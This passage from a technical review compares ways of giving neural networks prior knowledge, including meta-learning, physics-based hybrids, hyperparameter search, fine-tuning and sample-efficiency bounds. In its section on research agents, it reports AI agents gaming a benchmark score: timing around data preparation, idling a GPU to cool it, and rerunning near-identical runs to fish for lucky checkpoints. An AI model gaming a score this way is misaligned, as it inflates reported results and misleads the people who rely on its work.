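| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

A transformer with ordinary random weights is nearly useless here, but meta-training brings it within about five points of the convolutional network. After meta-training, even the fully connected network, which has no built-in assumptions about images, outperforms a randomly initialised convolutional network, though the LSTM still performs poorly. Convolution still helps, as the last column shows. When the training tasks came only from ancient alphabets, the convolutional network kept most of its accuracy, while the transformer lost more than a third of its accuracy.

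The third problem was to learn the remainder function, x mod m, for whole numbers x from 0 to 99. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on m from 1 to 20 and tested on m from 21 to 40. Every model had a mean squared error below 0.3 on the training values, but the errors on the test values were between 52 and 113, even when the examples covered every x. With those 100 examples, each architecture did better after ten ordinary training steps from random weights than after one step from its meta-learned start. The LSTM's predictions still resembled the remainder curves from meta-training. A learned prior can therefore be worse than none, as with the fair coin.

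These results weaken the claim that bias *must* be built into the architecture. A general network can learn much of the same bias from related tasks, if there are enough of them and the new task resembles them. The results are weaker evidence about hybrid by-design models. Convolution is a loose assumption about images, whereas the back-projection step in a CT network is an exact calculation, and none of the three problems had a known operator that a designer could have fixed in advance. The failure on larger m also suggests why such an operator might be useful, since a network with the remainder function built in would only have to find m.

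### What the learned weights contain

There is some doubt about what MAML's starting weights have learned. One possibility is *feature reuse*, where the lower layers already compute features that suit every task in the family, so adapting to a new task changes little except the last layer. The other is that the weights are set so that a few gradient steps reorganise the whole network. Finn and colleagues offered both descriptions in 2017, writing that adjusting mainly the top layer can suffice when the features are broadly suitable, and also that MAML makes the loss highly sensitive to small changes in the weights.

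Baxter's bound for shared features describes the first possibility, where *a* is the term for learning the last layer. Zakirov and Tkačik (2025), in *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, show that learning only the last layer can be enough. They started from a theory that the eye transmits as much information as possible with limited nerve activity, and used it to generate 490 artificial tasks, each to predict how a simulated cell responds to natural images. After meta-training, they froze the feature layers and fitted only a small linear layer and a simple statistical model for each of 86 real cells from a mouse's retina. This predicted the cells' responses better than a convolutional network designed for the purpose, except with eight or fewer examples, when even the linear layer was hard to fit and a much simpler model did better. Replacing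 the learned features with random ones lowered the accuracy, so the gain came from the learned features.

Arnold, Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot*, give evidence for the second possibility. They found that MAML adapts better with a deep network even when a shallow one could solve the tasks. Adding linear layers on top of a shallow network also helped, although these layers don't let it represent any new functions. Their explanation is that the upper layers act as a learned optimiser by transforming the gradients that reach the lower ones.

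We can see how in the one-number example by replacing θ with a product a · b, where a is the lower layer and b the upper, and starting from a = 1 and b = 2. The product is 2, as before, but the gradient for a now contains the factor b. With a step size of 0.2, a task with c = 3 moves a to 1.4 and b to 2.2, so the product becomes 3.08, whereas the single parameter would only have reached 2.2. For c = 1, the product becomes 1.08, so in both tasks one step brings it within 0.08 of the target. Two starts that compute the same function can therefore adapt at different speeds, and MAML can select between them.

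That speed is also specific to the family. For c = 50, the same step takes the product to 234, far past the target, while the single parameter moves to 11.6 without overshooting.

The two explanations imply different ways of training. If a method depends on learned adaptation, its training has to simulate adapting to one task after another. If it depends on reused features, ordinary pretraining on a large and varied dataset might supply them just as well, and the model can then be fine-tuned on each new task.

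## Tuning: general models adjusted by search and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a network that has already learned useful features requires little knowledge of the new problem. So does training many standard designs and keeping the one that scores best. Advocates of these two forms of tuning argue that hand-built knowledge helps a field at first but later holds it back.

### The case for building in little

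In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws this conclusion from seventy years of AI research. His argument starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. But over slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

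Sutton gives four examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models did better than systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering structure, not their own ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

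This history is persuasive evidence against building in one kind of knowledge, which Sutton describes as "how we think we think". But the winning chess and Go programs still contained the rules of the game as a fixed component, because a search program must compute which moves are legal and what position each one leads to. A hybrid CT network contains back-projection in much the same way. Sutton also notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. Cheaper computation does not by itself supply more data. A Go program can generate its own training games, but a hospital's data is limited by how many patients it has.

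Maier and colleagues call Sutton's argument well founded from a pure machine-learning perspective, but they summarise it too harshly. They write that he demands an end to research on hybrids and favours meta-learning in particular. His essay mentions neither, and the "meta-methods" it recommends are search and learning in general.

In reply, they cite Richard Hamming's remark that "the purpose of computing is insight" and argue that hybrids are worthwhile in medical imaging because they connect learned components to classical theory and enrich it. For example, an engineer can plot the trained CT weights and compare them with older ones. This is a good reason to use hybrids, but it doesn't contradict Sutton's forecast, because general methods could still become more accurate.

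One reply to Sutton that concerns accuracy is that known physics does not go out of date. X-rays will fade exponentially in tissue however cheap computing becomes, whereas linguists may revise their theory of phonemes. But reconstruction software usually contains a simplified version of the physical law. The formula y = Hx treats all the X-rays in a beam as having the same energy, whereas a real tube emits a range of energies and tissue absorbs the low ones more strongly. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that many imaging models have shortcomings in real systems. With enough scans, a general network could learn to correct such a simplification, so a formula can become outdated even if the law behind it does not. Comparing networks with and without built-in symmetries at increasing scale tests Sutton's forecast more directly than the history of chess can.

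### Search and the validation score

Gradient descent sets a network's weights, but someone has to choose the number and type of layers, the step size and the penalty weight λ. Researchers call these choices *hyperparameters*. To compare them, a designer splits the data into a training set and a *validation set*. For each candidate setting s, the procedure is

θ_s = the weights that minimise the training loss under setting s,

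s* = the setting whose weights θ_s have the lowest loss on the validation set.

Bilevel learning and MAML have the same two levels as search, but search needs only each candidate's score, not a derivative, so it can compare designs that have nothing in common. "Graduate student descent" is this search done by hand, and some researchers call it alchemy. Maier and colleagues say it persists because theory offers many kinds of layer, each suited to a different invariance, but doesn't specify which to use or in what order.

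The drawback is that every candidate needs its own training run. Four hyperparameters with five values each give 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Random sampling needs considerably fewer runs. If 5% of all combinations are good enough, 60 random draws have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many hyperparameters there are.

Designers can also stop training weak candidates early. Suppose they train 81 candidates for one hour each, keep the best third, triple the training time, and continue until one candidate gets 81 hours. Each of the five rounds takes 81 hours in total, so the search takes 405 hours, compared with 6,561 for training every candidate for 81 hours. However, a design that learns slowly drops out in the first round, even if it would have finished best.

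A search can only return one of the candidates it is given, so the designer's choice of candidates acts as a prior. For example, the curves g(x) = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2) all pass through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the true curve has c = 0.2 and the designer tries c = −1, 0 and 1. At x = 3, where the validation value is 4.2, these candidates predict −3, 3 and 9, so the designer keeps c = 0. More validation data would not help, because 0.2 was not among the candidates. Similarly, a search over convolutional networks of different depths always returns a network that treats every part of an image alike.

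Choosing by validation score also assumes that future cases will resemble the validation cases. If the fourth point came from another source and happened to be (3, 9), the designer would keep c = 1.

The validation score is also noisy. On 1,000 validation cases, the score of a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. If twenty such classifiers made independent errors, the best of them would look about 1.8 points better than it is. Candidates tested on the same cases tend to make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller. Careful researchers still report accuracy on a test set that played no part in the choice.

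### Plain models with careful tuning

Researchers often tune a new method for weeks and compare it with an older one they hardly tuned. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) removed this advantage with a testbed called DomainBed. The task was to train a classifier on images from several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and then use it on a source absent from training, such as sketches. The paper compared many specialised algorithms for this task on seven datasets, under the same conditions and with the same kind of random search for each. None beat plain training on the pooled images by more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

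They also compared three kinds of validation set: some images held back from each training source, a whole training source held back, and images from the target source, which a real user wouldn't have. They argue that an algorithm for this problem is incomplete until its inventor specifies how to choose its settings. That seems right, because the choice of validation data is one of the few places where assumptions about the unseen source can enter.

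Medical image segmentation, the task of marking organs or tumours in scans, gives a similar result. Isensee and colleagues (2021) built nnU-Net around an ordinary U-Net and automated its configuration. Rules translate properties of the dataset, such as the size and spacing of the images, into settings such as the depth of the network, and cross-validation determines some of the others. Without manual adjustment, nnU-Net beat most existing methods, including highly specialised ones, on 23 public datasets. Isensee and colleagues put a great deal of expert knowledge into the tuning procedure instead of the architecture, so this result does not show that building in little prior knowledge works better.

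Other groups later announced better architectures, many of them transformers. In *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024), Isensee, Wald and colleagues repeated the comparisons with strong baselines, more datasets and attention to computing budgets, and many of the claimed advantages disappeared. The best results came from convolutional U-Nets inside the nnU-Net framework, enlarged to use modern hardware. Isensee's group has an interest in this outcome, though the datasets are public. The results partly support Sutton's argument, since larger models did better, but an architecture with a built-in assumption about images still performed best.

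TabPFN now outperforms tuned tree ensembles on tabular data, so carefully tuning a familiar model is no longer enough there. A well-tuned plain model is still a strong baseline, but a good enough prior can clearly beat it.

### How much of the pretrained weights survives

In fine-tuning, the pretrained weights θ₀ are the prior, and the designer decides how far training may move away from them. A simple model shows how the step size affects this. Along any one direction in weight space, approximate the loss on the new task by ½h(θ − θ*)², where θ* is the best value for the new task and the curvature h measures how strongly the new examples determine that direction. After k gradient steps of size η,

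θₖ − θ* = (1 − ηh)ᵏ (θ₀ − θ*).

With η = 0.1 and 50 steps, the weights keep 0.5% of their original distance from θ* along a direction with h = 1, and 95% along a direction with h = 0.01. So fine-tuning overwrites the old weights in directions where the new data are informative and leaves them almost unchanged in the others. A larger step size or longer training overwrites more. If ηh exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training destroys the old weights without learning the new task.

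A penalty on the distance from θ₀ has a similar effect, but it lasts however long training continues. Adding (μ/2)(θ − θ₀)² to the loss moves the minimum to

(hθ* + μθ₀)/(h + μ).

With μ = 0.1, the pretrained value gets a weight of 9% where h = 1 and 91% where h = 0.01. The calculation is the same as for the single noisy pixel in the discussion of regularisers. It amounts to assuming, before seeing the new data, that the right weights are normally distributed around the pretrained ones.

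Freezing a layer sets its step size to zero. Usually the designer freezes the early layers, which compute general features, and trains the last one or two. The frozen features stay exactly the same, so any information they leave out stays missing. If the frozen layers discard colour, for example, the final layers cannot learn to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones of the same shape.

*Low-rank adaptation* freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction AB, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W₀ has 16.8 million entries. If A has eight columns and B has eight rows, together they have 65,536, or 0.4% as many, and training can change what the layer computes along at most eight directions.

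These methods control the strength of the prior, but its content comes from the pretraining data, and the designer may not know what it is. Researchers have only recently begun to test which assumptions are built into fine-tuned foundation models. The designer usually chooses the step size, the penalty and which layers to freeze by validation score, so fine-tuning also involves a search.

### Agents that do the tuning

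A language-model agent can run a search, since a search needs only candidates and a score. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 such runs by 18 models. Each agent started from a script that trains a small language model with 124 million parameters. Without internet access, it tried to reach a fixed validation loss in as few training steps as possible. The starting script needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the starting script and the human record. The next best model, Opus 5, closed 54%.

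Almost all the models found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The stronger ones were better at telling small improvements from noise. They repeated borderline results with several random seeds and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

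An agent also brings a prior, because it draws its candidates from the research literature in its training data. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes a contest to train a classifier of small colour photographs to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Fable 5 cut the record from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds by starting with shrunken images and enlarging them during training. This technique was common on a larger photograph dataset, but nobody had published it for the one used in the contest. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 considered the same idea but never tried it. Neither beat the record, and their gains over an older starting script came mostly from shortening the training schedule.

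The same experiment shows that an agent can exploit an imperfect score. The timing software recorded a 22% improvement for Fable 5, but in its best run only 7.6% remained after the researchers removed changes that took advantage of how the run was timed. For example, the agent prepared data before the timing began and left the graphics card idle for 60 seconds so that it would cool down and run faster.

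METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared agents with people on a similar contest. In July it estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,400 of labour, for each 1% improvement. Agents were better value than people only for budgets up to about $3,000, even though METR spent more than $10,000 on its runs. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, while those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were real but modest. In the AI newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark describes an earlier benchmark that gave agents ten hours on one graphics card to build a fine-tuning pipeline from scratch. They succeeded, but did not do as well as people.

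Agents have improved quickly since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used AI models to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those using Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what the group using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

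Results are weaker when there is no existing score to measure success. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise distinguishes narrow tasks with easily checked results from research as a whole.

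In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested models on invention as well as tuning. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to devise a new method for training a language model after pretraining, and compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing known techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short of the human method.

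Both agents also deliberately used the best-of-twenty effect, rerunning nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. The purpose stated in Fable 5's transcript is "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person therefore still has to check an agent's results on fresh data, and the amount of checking grows with the number of candidates the agent tries.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

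The main objection to tuning, which applies even to an honest search, is that a validation score can only separate candidates that behave differently on the validation data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training population.

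Suppose a model predicts tumours from two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the scan shows a mass with an irregular edge, and the second, x₂, is 1 if the scan comes from the machine in the cancer ward. In all the hospital's scans, the two inputs agree, and the patient has a tumour exactly when both are 1. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and reports a tumour if the result is above 0.5. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the training and validation scans perfectly.

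Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its random initial value. Weights that start at (0.3, −0.1) end at (0.7, 0.3), and weights that start at (−0.4, 0.2) end at (0.2, 0.8). At another hospital, a patient with an irregular mass is scanned on a general machine, so x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The first model outputs 0.7 and detects the tumour, while the second outputs 0.2 and misses it. Testing on more validation scans from the first hospital would never reveal this difference.

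D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in large networks for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They retrained models, changing little more than the random seed. The retrained models scored almost equally on held-out data but differed on stress tests, such as retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from training.

One remedy is better validation data. In the example, a single irregular mass scanned on a general machine would separate the two models, but someone has to suspect the problem before they look for that scan. Another remedy is to prefer some of the tied solutions over others. A general preference for simplicity doesn't help here, because the smallest weights that fit are (0.5, 0.5), which still take half the score from the machine and leave the new patient exactly on the threshold. The useful knowledge is specific to the application. A scanner's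 location does not cause tumours, so w₂ should be zero.

Miller reviews remedies that restrict the possible solutions in this way, focusing mainly on hybrid models. Fixing a known operation removes the ambiguity in that part of the calculation, but the learned parts can still be underspecified. For instance, a CT network with a fixed back-projection could learn different filters from different random seeds if its training scans don't determine the filters.

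## Which route needs fewer training examples

Part of a hybrid's calculation is fixed in advance, so it has less to learn and should need fewer training examples than a network that learns everything. The 2019 error bound for hybrids doesn't quantify this reduction because it has no term for the amount of training data. Maier and colleagues added that term in their 2026 risk estimator.

### An error formula that includes the data

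For a network trained on N examples, they bound the expected squared error by a sum over the learned layers:

expected squared error ≤ Σᵢ Aᵢ · ( Cᵢ²/nᵢ + κᵢ · pᵢ · log N / N ).

The term Cᵢ²/nᵢ is the approximation error of layer i, which more data does not reduce. It is large if the layer has to compute a complicated function (Cᵢ) and is too narrow (nᵢ). The other term is the estimation error, which comes from having only N examples, so it shrinks as N grows. It also grows with the number of trainable parameters pᵢ. Here κᵢ is a constant, and Aᵢ measures how much the later layers can magnify an error made in layer i. A known layer has neither error, so it adds nothing to the sum.

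The proof assumes that each step of the true calculation magnifies differences by a limited factor, and that each learned layer obeys a bound like the one in brackets. Andrew Barron proved such a bound in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer. Working out the constants for modern architectures is still an open problem.

Although a known layer adds no error of its own, it can magnify the errors of the layers before it. If W is the only learned layer in filtered back-projection, its factor A is 8‖K‖²‖Hᵀ‖², where ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch its input. If a single learned matrix replaces the whole calculation up to the final ReLU, A is only 2. So the formula alone doesn't tell us how much data the hybrid saves. Maier and colleagues therefore fit two numbers to the measured errors of each model:

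error ≈ floor + slope · log N / N.

The floor is the lowest error they measured, and the slope describes how quickly the error falls towards it.

### Five CT experiments

The experiment compared two models on simulated scans of random ellipses. The hybrid computes ReLU(HᵀKWy) and learns only W. For the three smallest image sizes, a fixed approximate inverse of the scan matrix replaced the filter and back-projection, HᵀK. The other model computes ReLU(My), where M is a dense matrix with a learned weight for every pair of reading and pixel. Training sets ranged from 4 to 64 examples for the three smallest sizes and from 4 to 2,048 for the other two.

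| Image size | Weights in the hybrid | Weights in the dense matrix | Ratio of weights | Ratio of fitted slopes | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 80 | 5,120 | 64 | 8.1 | Hybrid at every N |
| 16 × 16 | 320 | 81,920 | 256 | 4.5 | Hybrid at every N |
| 32 × 32 | 1,280 | 1.3 million | 1,024 | 2.1 | Hybrid at every N |
| 128 × 128 | 7,680 | 126 million | 16,384 | 8.5 | Hybrid at small N, dense matrix at 2,048 |
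| 256 × 256 | 23,040 | 1.5 billion | 65,536 | 15.7 | Hybrid at every N |

For the largest images, the error is the squared error relative to the squared size of the true image. With N = 64, log N / N is 4.16/64 = 0.065, so the fitted errors are

hybrid: 0.00095 + 0.00632 · 0.065 ≈ 0.0014,

dense matrix: 0.00163 + 0.0994 · 0.065 ≈ 0.0081.

Taking square roots gives relative errors of about 3.7% and 9.0%. By the same formula, the hybrid needs 17 examples to reach an error of 0.002, and the dense matrix needs about 2,050.

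The formula is less reliable outside the range of the measurements. The floor for the dense matrix is the lowest error seen with up to 2,048 examples, and it would probably fall with more. Because this floor is higher than the hybrid's, the formula taken literally implies that no amount of data would let the dense matrix catch up. Maier and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the dense matrix would need ten to a hundred times as many examples as the hybrid to match it.

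At 128 × 128 pixels, the dense matrix overtook the hybrid, reaching a relative error of about 4.7% with 2,048 examples, while the hybrid had levelled off at about 5.5%. Maier and colleagues explain that they designed the hybrid for scans that miss a whole range of angles, whereas these scans had 60 views spread evenly over a half-turn. Adjusting the weight of each reading probably can't remove the artefacts caused by the gaps between views, and more examples don't reduce this error. The hybrid still reached its plateau with about a thirtieth of the data.

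### Why the parameter count misleads

The hybrid has up to 65,536 times fewer weights than the dense matrix, but the slopes differ only by a factor of 2 to 16. Across the three smallest sizes, the ratio of weights rises from 64 to 1,024 while the ratio of slopes falls from 8.1 to 2.1.

One reason is that the dense matrix M was fitted with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Every row of M is then a combination of the N training scans, so with 64 scans the matrix can respond to at most 64 independent patterns in the readings, however many entries it has. The images are also simple. Each contains one to four ellipses, and six numbers describe an ellipse, so 24 numbers are enough for any image. A model with 1.5 billion weights can learn such images from far fewer than 1.5 billion examples. So the small size of Frangi-Net, the hybrid for finding blood vessels, is not in itself evidence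 that it needs less data.

The dense matrix is also a weak baseline. At 512 × 512 pixels its weights alone would take up more than 90 gigabytes, and it has neither the physics of the scanner nor the convolutions of an ordinary image network. A U-Net that cleans up the output of filtered back-projection is a more realistic baseline, but it already includes the known back-projection. The experiments show that some physics is much better than none when data are scarce, but not that building physics into the network takes less data than using it in a penalty or learning a prior from other images.

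The comparison has smaller problems too. For the two largest sizes, Maier and colleagues trained the hybrid by gradient descent but the dense matrix by ridge regression, so the training method could explain part of the difference. They averaged over only three random seeds and used no real scans.

### How many labels a penalty replaces

A training penalty doesn't need labels, so it may reduce the number a network requires. Yang and Ren (2022), in *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks*, calculated this reduction for very wide networks that learn from both labels and imperfect knowledge.

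Let r be the error that the user wants to reach. Let q_K be the error of a network that learns from the knowledge alone, and q_L the error of one that learns from the labels, which may be noisy, with the knowledge smoothing them. Both networks have unlimited data, so q_K and q_L measure the quality of the two sources. There are three cases:

- If q_K ≤ r, the knowledge is good enough alone and no labels are needed.
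- If q_K > r but r/q_K + r/q_L ≥ 1, the knowledge reduces the number of labels.
- If r/q_K + r/q_L < 1, the guarantee fails for any amount of data.

In the middle case, their result simplifies to a multiplier of (1 − r/q_K)² on the number of labels needed, where r is the target error and q_K is the error of the knowledge. Without the knowledge, that number grows in proportion to 1/r⁴. If the knowledge has an error of 0.2, the multiplier for a target of 0.1 is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, which saves three quarters of the labels. The multiplier is 0.81 for a target of 0.02 and 0.98 for a target of 0.002. Imperfect knowledge therefore saves most of the labels when a rough answer will do and hardly any when the user wants high accuracy. The labels also have to be accurate enough. With a target of 0.1 and a label error q_L of 0.3, r/q_K + r/q_L is 0.5 + 0.33, which is below 1, so the target cannot be reached.

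Physics-informed networks can be trained without measurements from the interior of the domain if the equation and its initial and boundary conditions determine the solution. Training may still fail to find that solution, as happened with the convection equation.

Yang and Ren's formulas are upper bounds that leave out constants, so the multiplier is only a rough guide. In their small experiment, a network learned an artificial function from noisy labels, and the prior knowledge was a range that contained the true value at every input. The penalty lowered the test error most when the labels were few and noisy, and a narrower range helped more than a wider one.

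### Faster learning from a correct equation

Statisticians have studied the same problem by asking how fast the error falls as the data grow. Suppose we measure a quantity u(t) with noise at N different times. If we know only that its average slope is limited, no method can guarantee that the squared error falls faster than about N^(−2/3). If we also know that u obeys the equation u′ = −2u, only the starting value is unknown, and the squared error falls like 1/N. With 1,000 measurements and ignoring constants, the squared error is 0.01 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

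The slower speed is an example of a Sobolev minimax rate, the best speed that any method can guarantee from smoothness alone. Doumèche, Bach and Biau (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, proved for linear equations that a fit with both a smoothness penalty and an equation penalty is at least this fast, and faster if the true function nearly satisfies the equation. A wrong equation can therefore remove the advantage, but it doesn't make the rate worse than that of smoothness alone. Scampicchio, Toso and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed learning under mixing*, extended this type of result to measurements that depend on one another, such as successive readings from the same machine. Dependence normally makes each reading less informative, but an accurate law restores the fast rate of independent data.

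Few proofs show that a physics penalty improves the error rate. *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method* (2025) lists only three earlier ones. According to *Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (2025), much of the theory also assumes that the governing equation is completely known, but in practice its source terms or boundary conditions are often incomplete.

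*Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods* (2026) studies how well a function can be learned from n measurements of it and m noisy measurements of how well it obeys a law. At first, the error falls as both n and m grow. Once m is large enough, the error falls with n at the same rate as if the law were known exactly, and only more measurements of the function reduce it further.

For learned reconstruction, Ratti gives a more general estimate, which applies to some learned regularisers and to models that repeat a layer until it settles. Let m now be the number of training pairs and d the number of parameters. The extra error from having only m pairs is at most proportional to

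√(d log d) / √m

if images and readings are bounded, and to d log d / √m if they have the wider spread typical of Gaussian noise. In both cases, four times as much data halves this error. A small regulariser has an advantage here, but so does a small network of any other kind. The estimate also ignores the approximation error, which is usually where a small model pays for its size. Ratti shows too that the error can shrink at a rate of 1/√m even with infinitely many parameters, if the set of allowed parameters is restricted enough, for example to sufficiently smooth functions. This is another reason not to judge data needs by counting weights.

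### Few-shot classification without meta-learning

Two studies found that ordinary pretraining does about as well as meta-learning in few-shot classification, where meta-learning should have its greatest advantage. In this setting, a model has to distinguish new classes using one or five labelled examples of each.

*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested four meta-learning methods and two plain ones under the same conditions. The experiments used 64 of the 100 classes in mini-ImageNet for training, with 600 photographs per class. The first plain method trains an ordinary classifier on those 64 classes, then freezes all but the last layer and replaces that layer with one fitted to the few examples of the new classes. The second is a variant that compares the direction of the features and ignores their size, which makes the features of photographs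 in the same class more similar.

Besides MAML, they tested three other meta-learning methods. ProtoNet averages the features of each class and assigns a new photograph to the nearest average, MatchingNet compares the photograph with every labelled example, and RelationNet trains a network to make the comparison. The table shows accuracy in telling five new classes apart. The last column is for a deeper network trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on distinguishing bird species.

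| Method | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class | 5 examples, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pretraining | 42.1% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Plain pretraining, direction only | 48.2% | 66.4% | 62.0% |
| MAML | 46.5% | 62.7% | 51.3% |
| ProtoNet | 44.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| MatchingNet | 48.1% | 63.5% | 53.1% |
| RelationNet | 49.3% | 66.6% | 57.7% |

The better plain method is about level with the best meta-learning method on mini-ImageNet, and plain pretraining is ahead on birds. Earlier papers underestimated plain pretraining because they trained it badly. Without cropping, flipping and recolouring the training photographs, its accuracy with five examples was only 54.5%, and this weak baseline accounted for a good part of meta-learning's apparent gain. With deeper networks, the gaps between methods narrowed sharply on the birds-only dataset, and some meta-learning methods fell behind the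 plain ones on mini-ImageNet with five examples.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a stronger network in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*. They trained the network on all the training tasks merged into one classification problem, froze its features and fitted a linear classifier to each new task. On mini-ImageNet this gave 62.0% accuracy with one example per class and 79.6% with five. MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learning method, gave 62.6% and 78.6% with the same type of network. On a larger dataset with 608 classes, plain pretraining was ahead by about four points with one example per class and three with five. Training a second copy of the network to imitate the first raised the mini-ImageNet results to 64.8% and 82.1%. These results support the feature-reuse explanation of MAML.

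Frozen features are not always enough, however. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025) compared pretraining and meta-learning methods for recognising crops from a few time series per type. Fine-tuning the whole network was more accurate than fine-tuning only the last layer in every case. Even a meta-learning method that trains the network to adapt through its last layer alone had no advantage when only that layer was tuned.

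In all of these comparisons, "few examples" counts only the examples used in the final step. Before seeing its five examples per class, a model for mini-ImageNet has learned from 64 × 600 = 38,400 labelled photographs. TabPFN similarly relies on its millions of synthetic tables. A prior from related tasks reduces the data needed for a new task, but learning that prior requires data from the related tasks.

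### Small-data tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests on scientific problems mostly compare one route with a model that lacks the prior. *A Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Thermal Ranking of Low-Cost Wall Materials* (2026) trains a neural operator, a network that learns to map a whole problem description to its solution, with and without a physics penalty. The training sets are nested, so each larger set contains the smaller ones, with up to 1,200 examples. The penalty helped most with little data, and the two models' results converged as the data grew. It also cut the variation between random starts to about a third.

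*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Entropy Prediction in Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) reports a similar reduction in training data for a simulated chemical reactor. With the penalty, 30% of the training data was enough to predict a concentration to within 2%, while the same accuracy without the penalty took at least 70%. The study tested only seven amounts of data, with none between 30% and 50% or between 50% and 70%, so the twofold reduction is a rough estimate.

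*Differentiable Physics-Neural Models enable Learning of Non-Markovian Closures* (2025) compared a hybrid of a coarse physical simulation and a neural network with a purely data-driven model. Both models trained on 26 detailed simulations, and by the end of a 600-second prediction the hybrid's mean squared error was about half that of the data-driven model. The hybrid also predicted better with only 8 training simulations. This comparison is more realistic than the one with the dense matrix, but it covers only one physical problem.

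Networks also have to compete with older methods that work well on small datasets. Katsuba, Rudenko and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed neural networks in the small-data regime*, compared several physics-informed networks with classical regression methods on problems such as flow through porous material. With 20 and with 50 labelled values, at least one of the networks had the best average score in every comparison of interpolation and of forecasting with the help of the equation. The networks took far more computation to fit than the classical methods. Counting the best of several networks also favours them, because a user has to choose one before knowing which will do best, and 20 labels leave little data for choosing.

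The amount of data each method uses is often unclear as well. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of methods for predicting when machines will fail, found that researchers rarely run experiments specifically to test data efficiency. Existing results generally suggest that models with built-in physics lose less accuracy when they have less training data. But some of these models also train on simulated data, and few papers report all the resources used for running simulations, calibrating the physical model and taking real measurements. A method that needs 50 real measurements and 10,000 simulated ones is data-efficient only if the simulations are accurate and take few resources to run.

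### Which comparisons are fair

A fair test gives each model the same data, including any used before the task begins, and the same tuning effort. The wall-material study comes close to this for penalties because its two models differ only in the penalty. Chen and colleagues' experiments compare meta-learning and pretraining fairly, since both start from the same photographs and the same type of network. The CT experiments are fair in their data but not in the model they use for comparison.

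None of these studies tests a hybrid, a training penalty and a meta-learned model on the same small dataset. The nearest is the CT comparison by Hertrich and colleagues, in which a regulariser trained on photographs and adjusted on only five CT images came close to an unrolled network trained on thousands of scans. But they didn't retrain the unrolled network or the U-Net on smaller sets, so we don't know how far their accuracy would have fallen.

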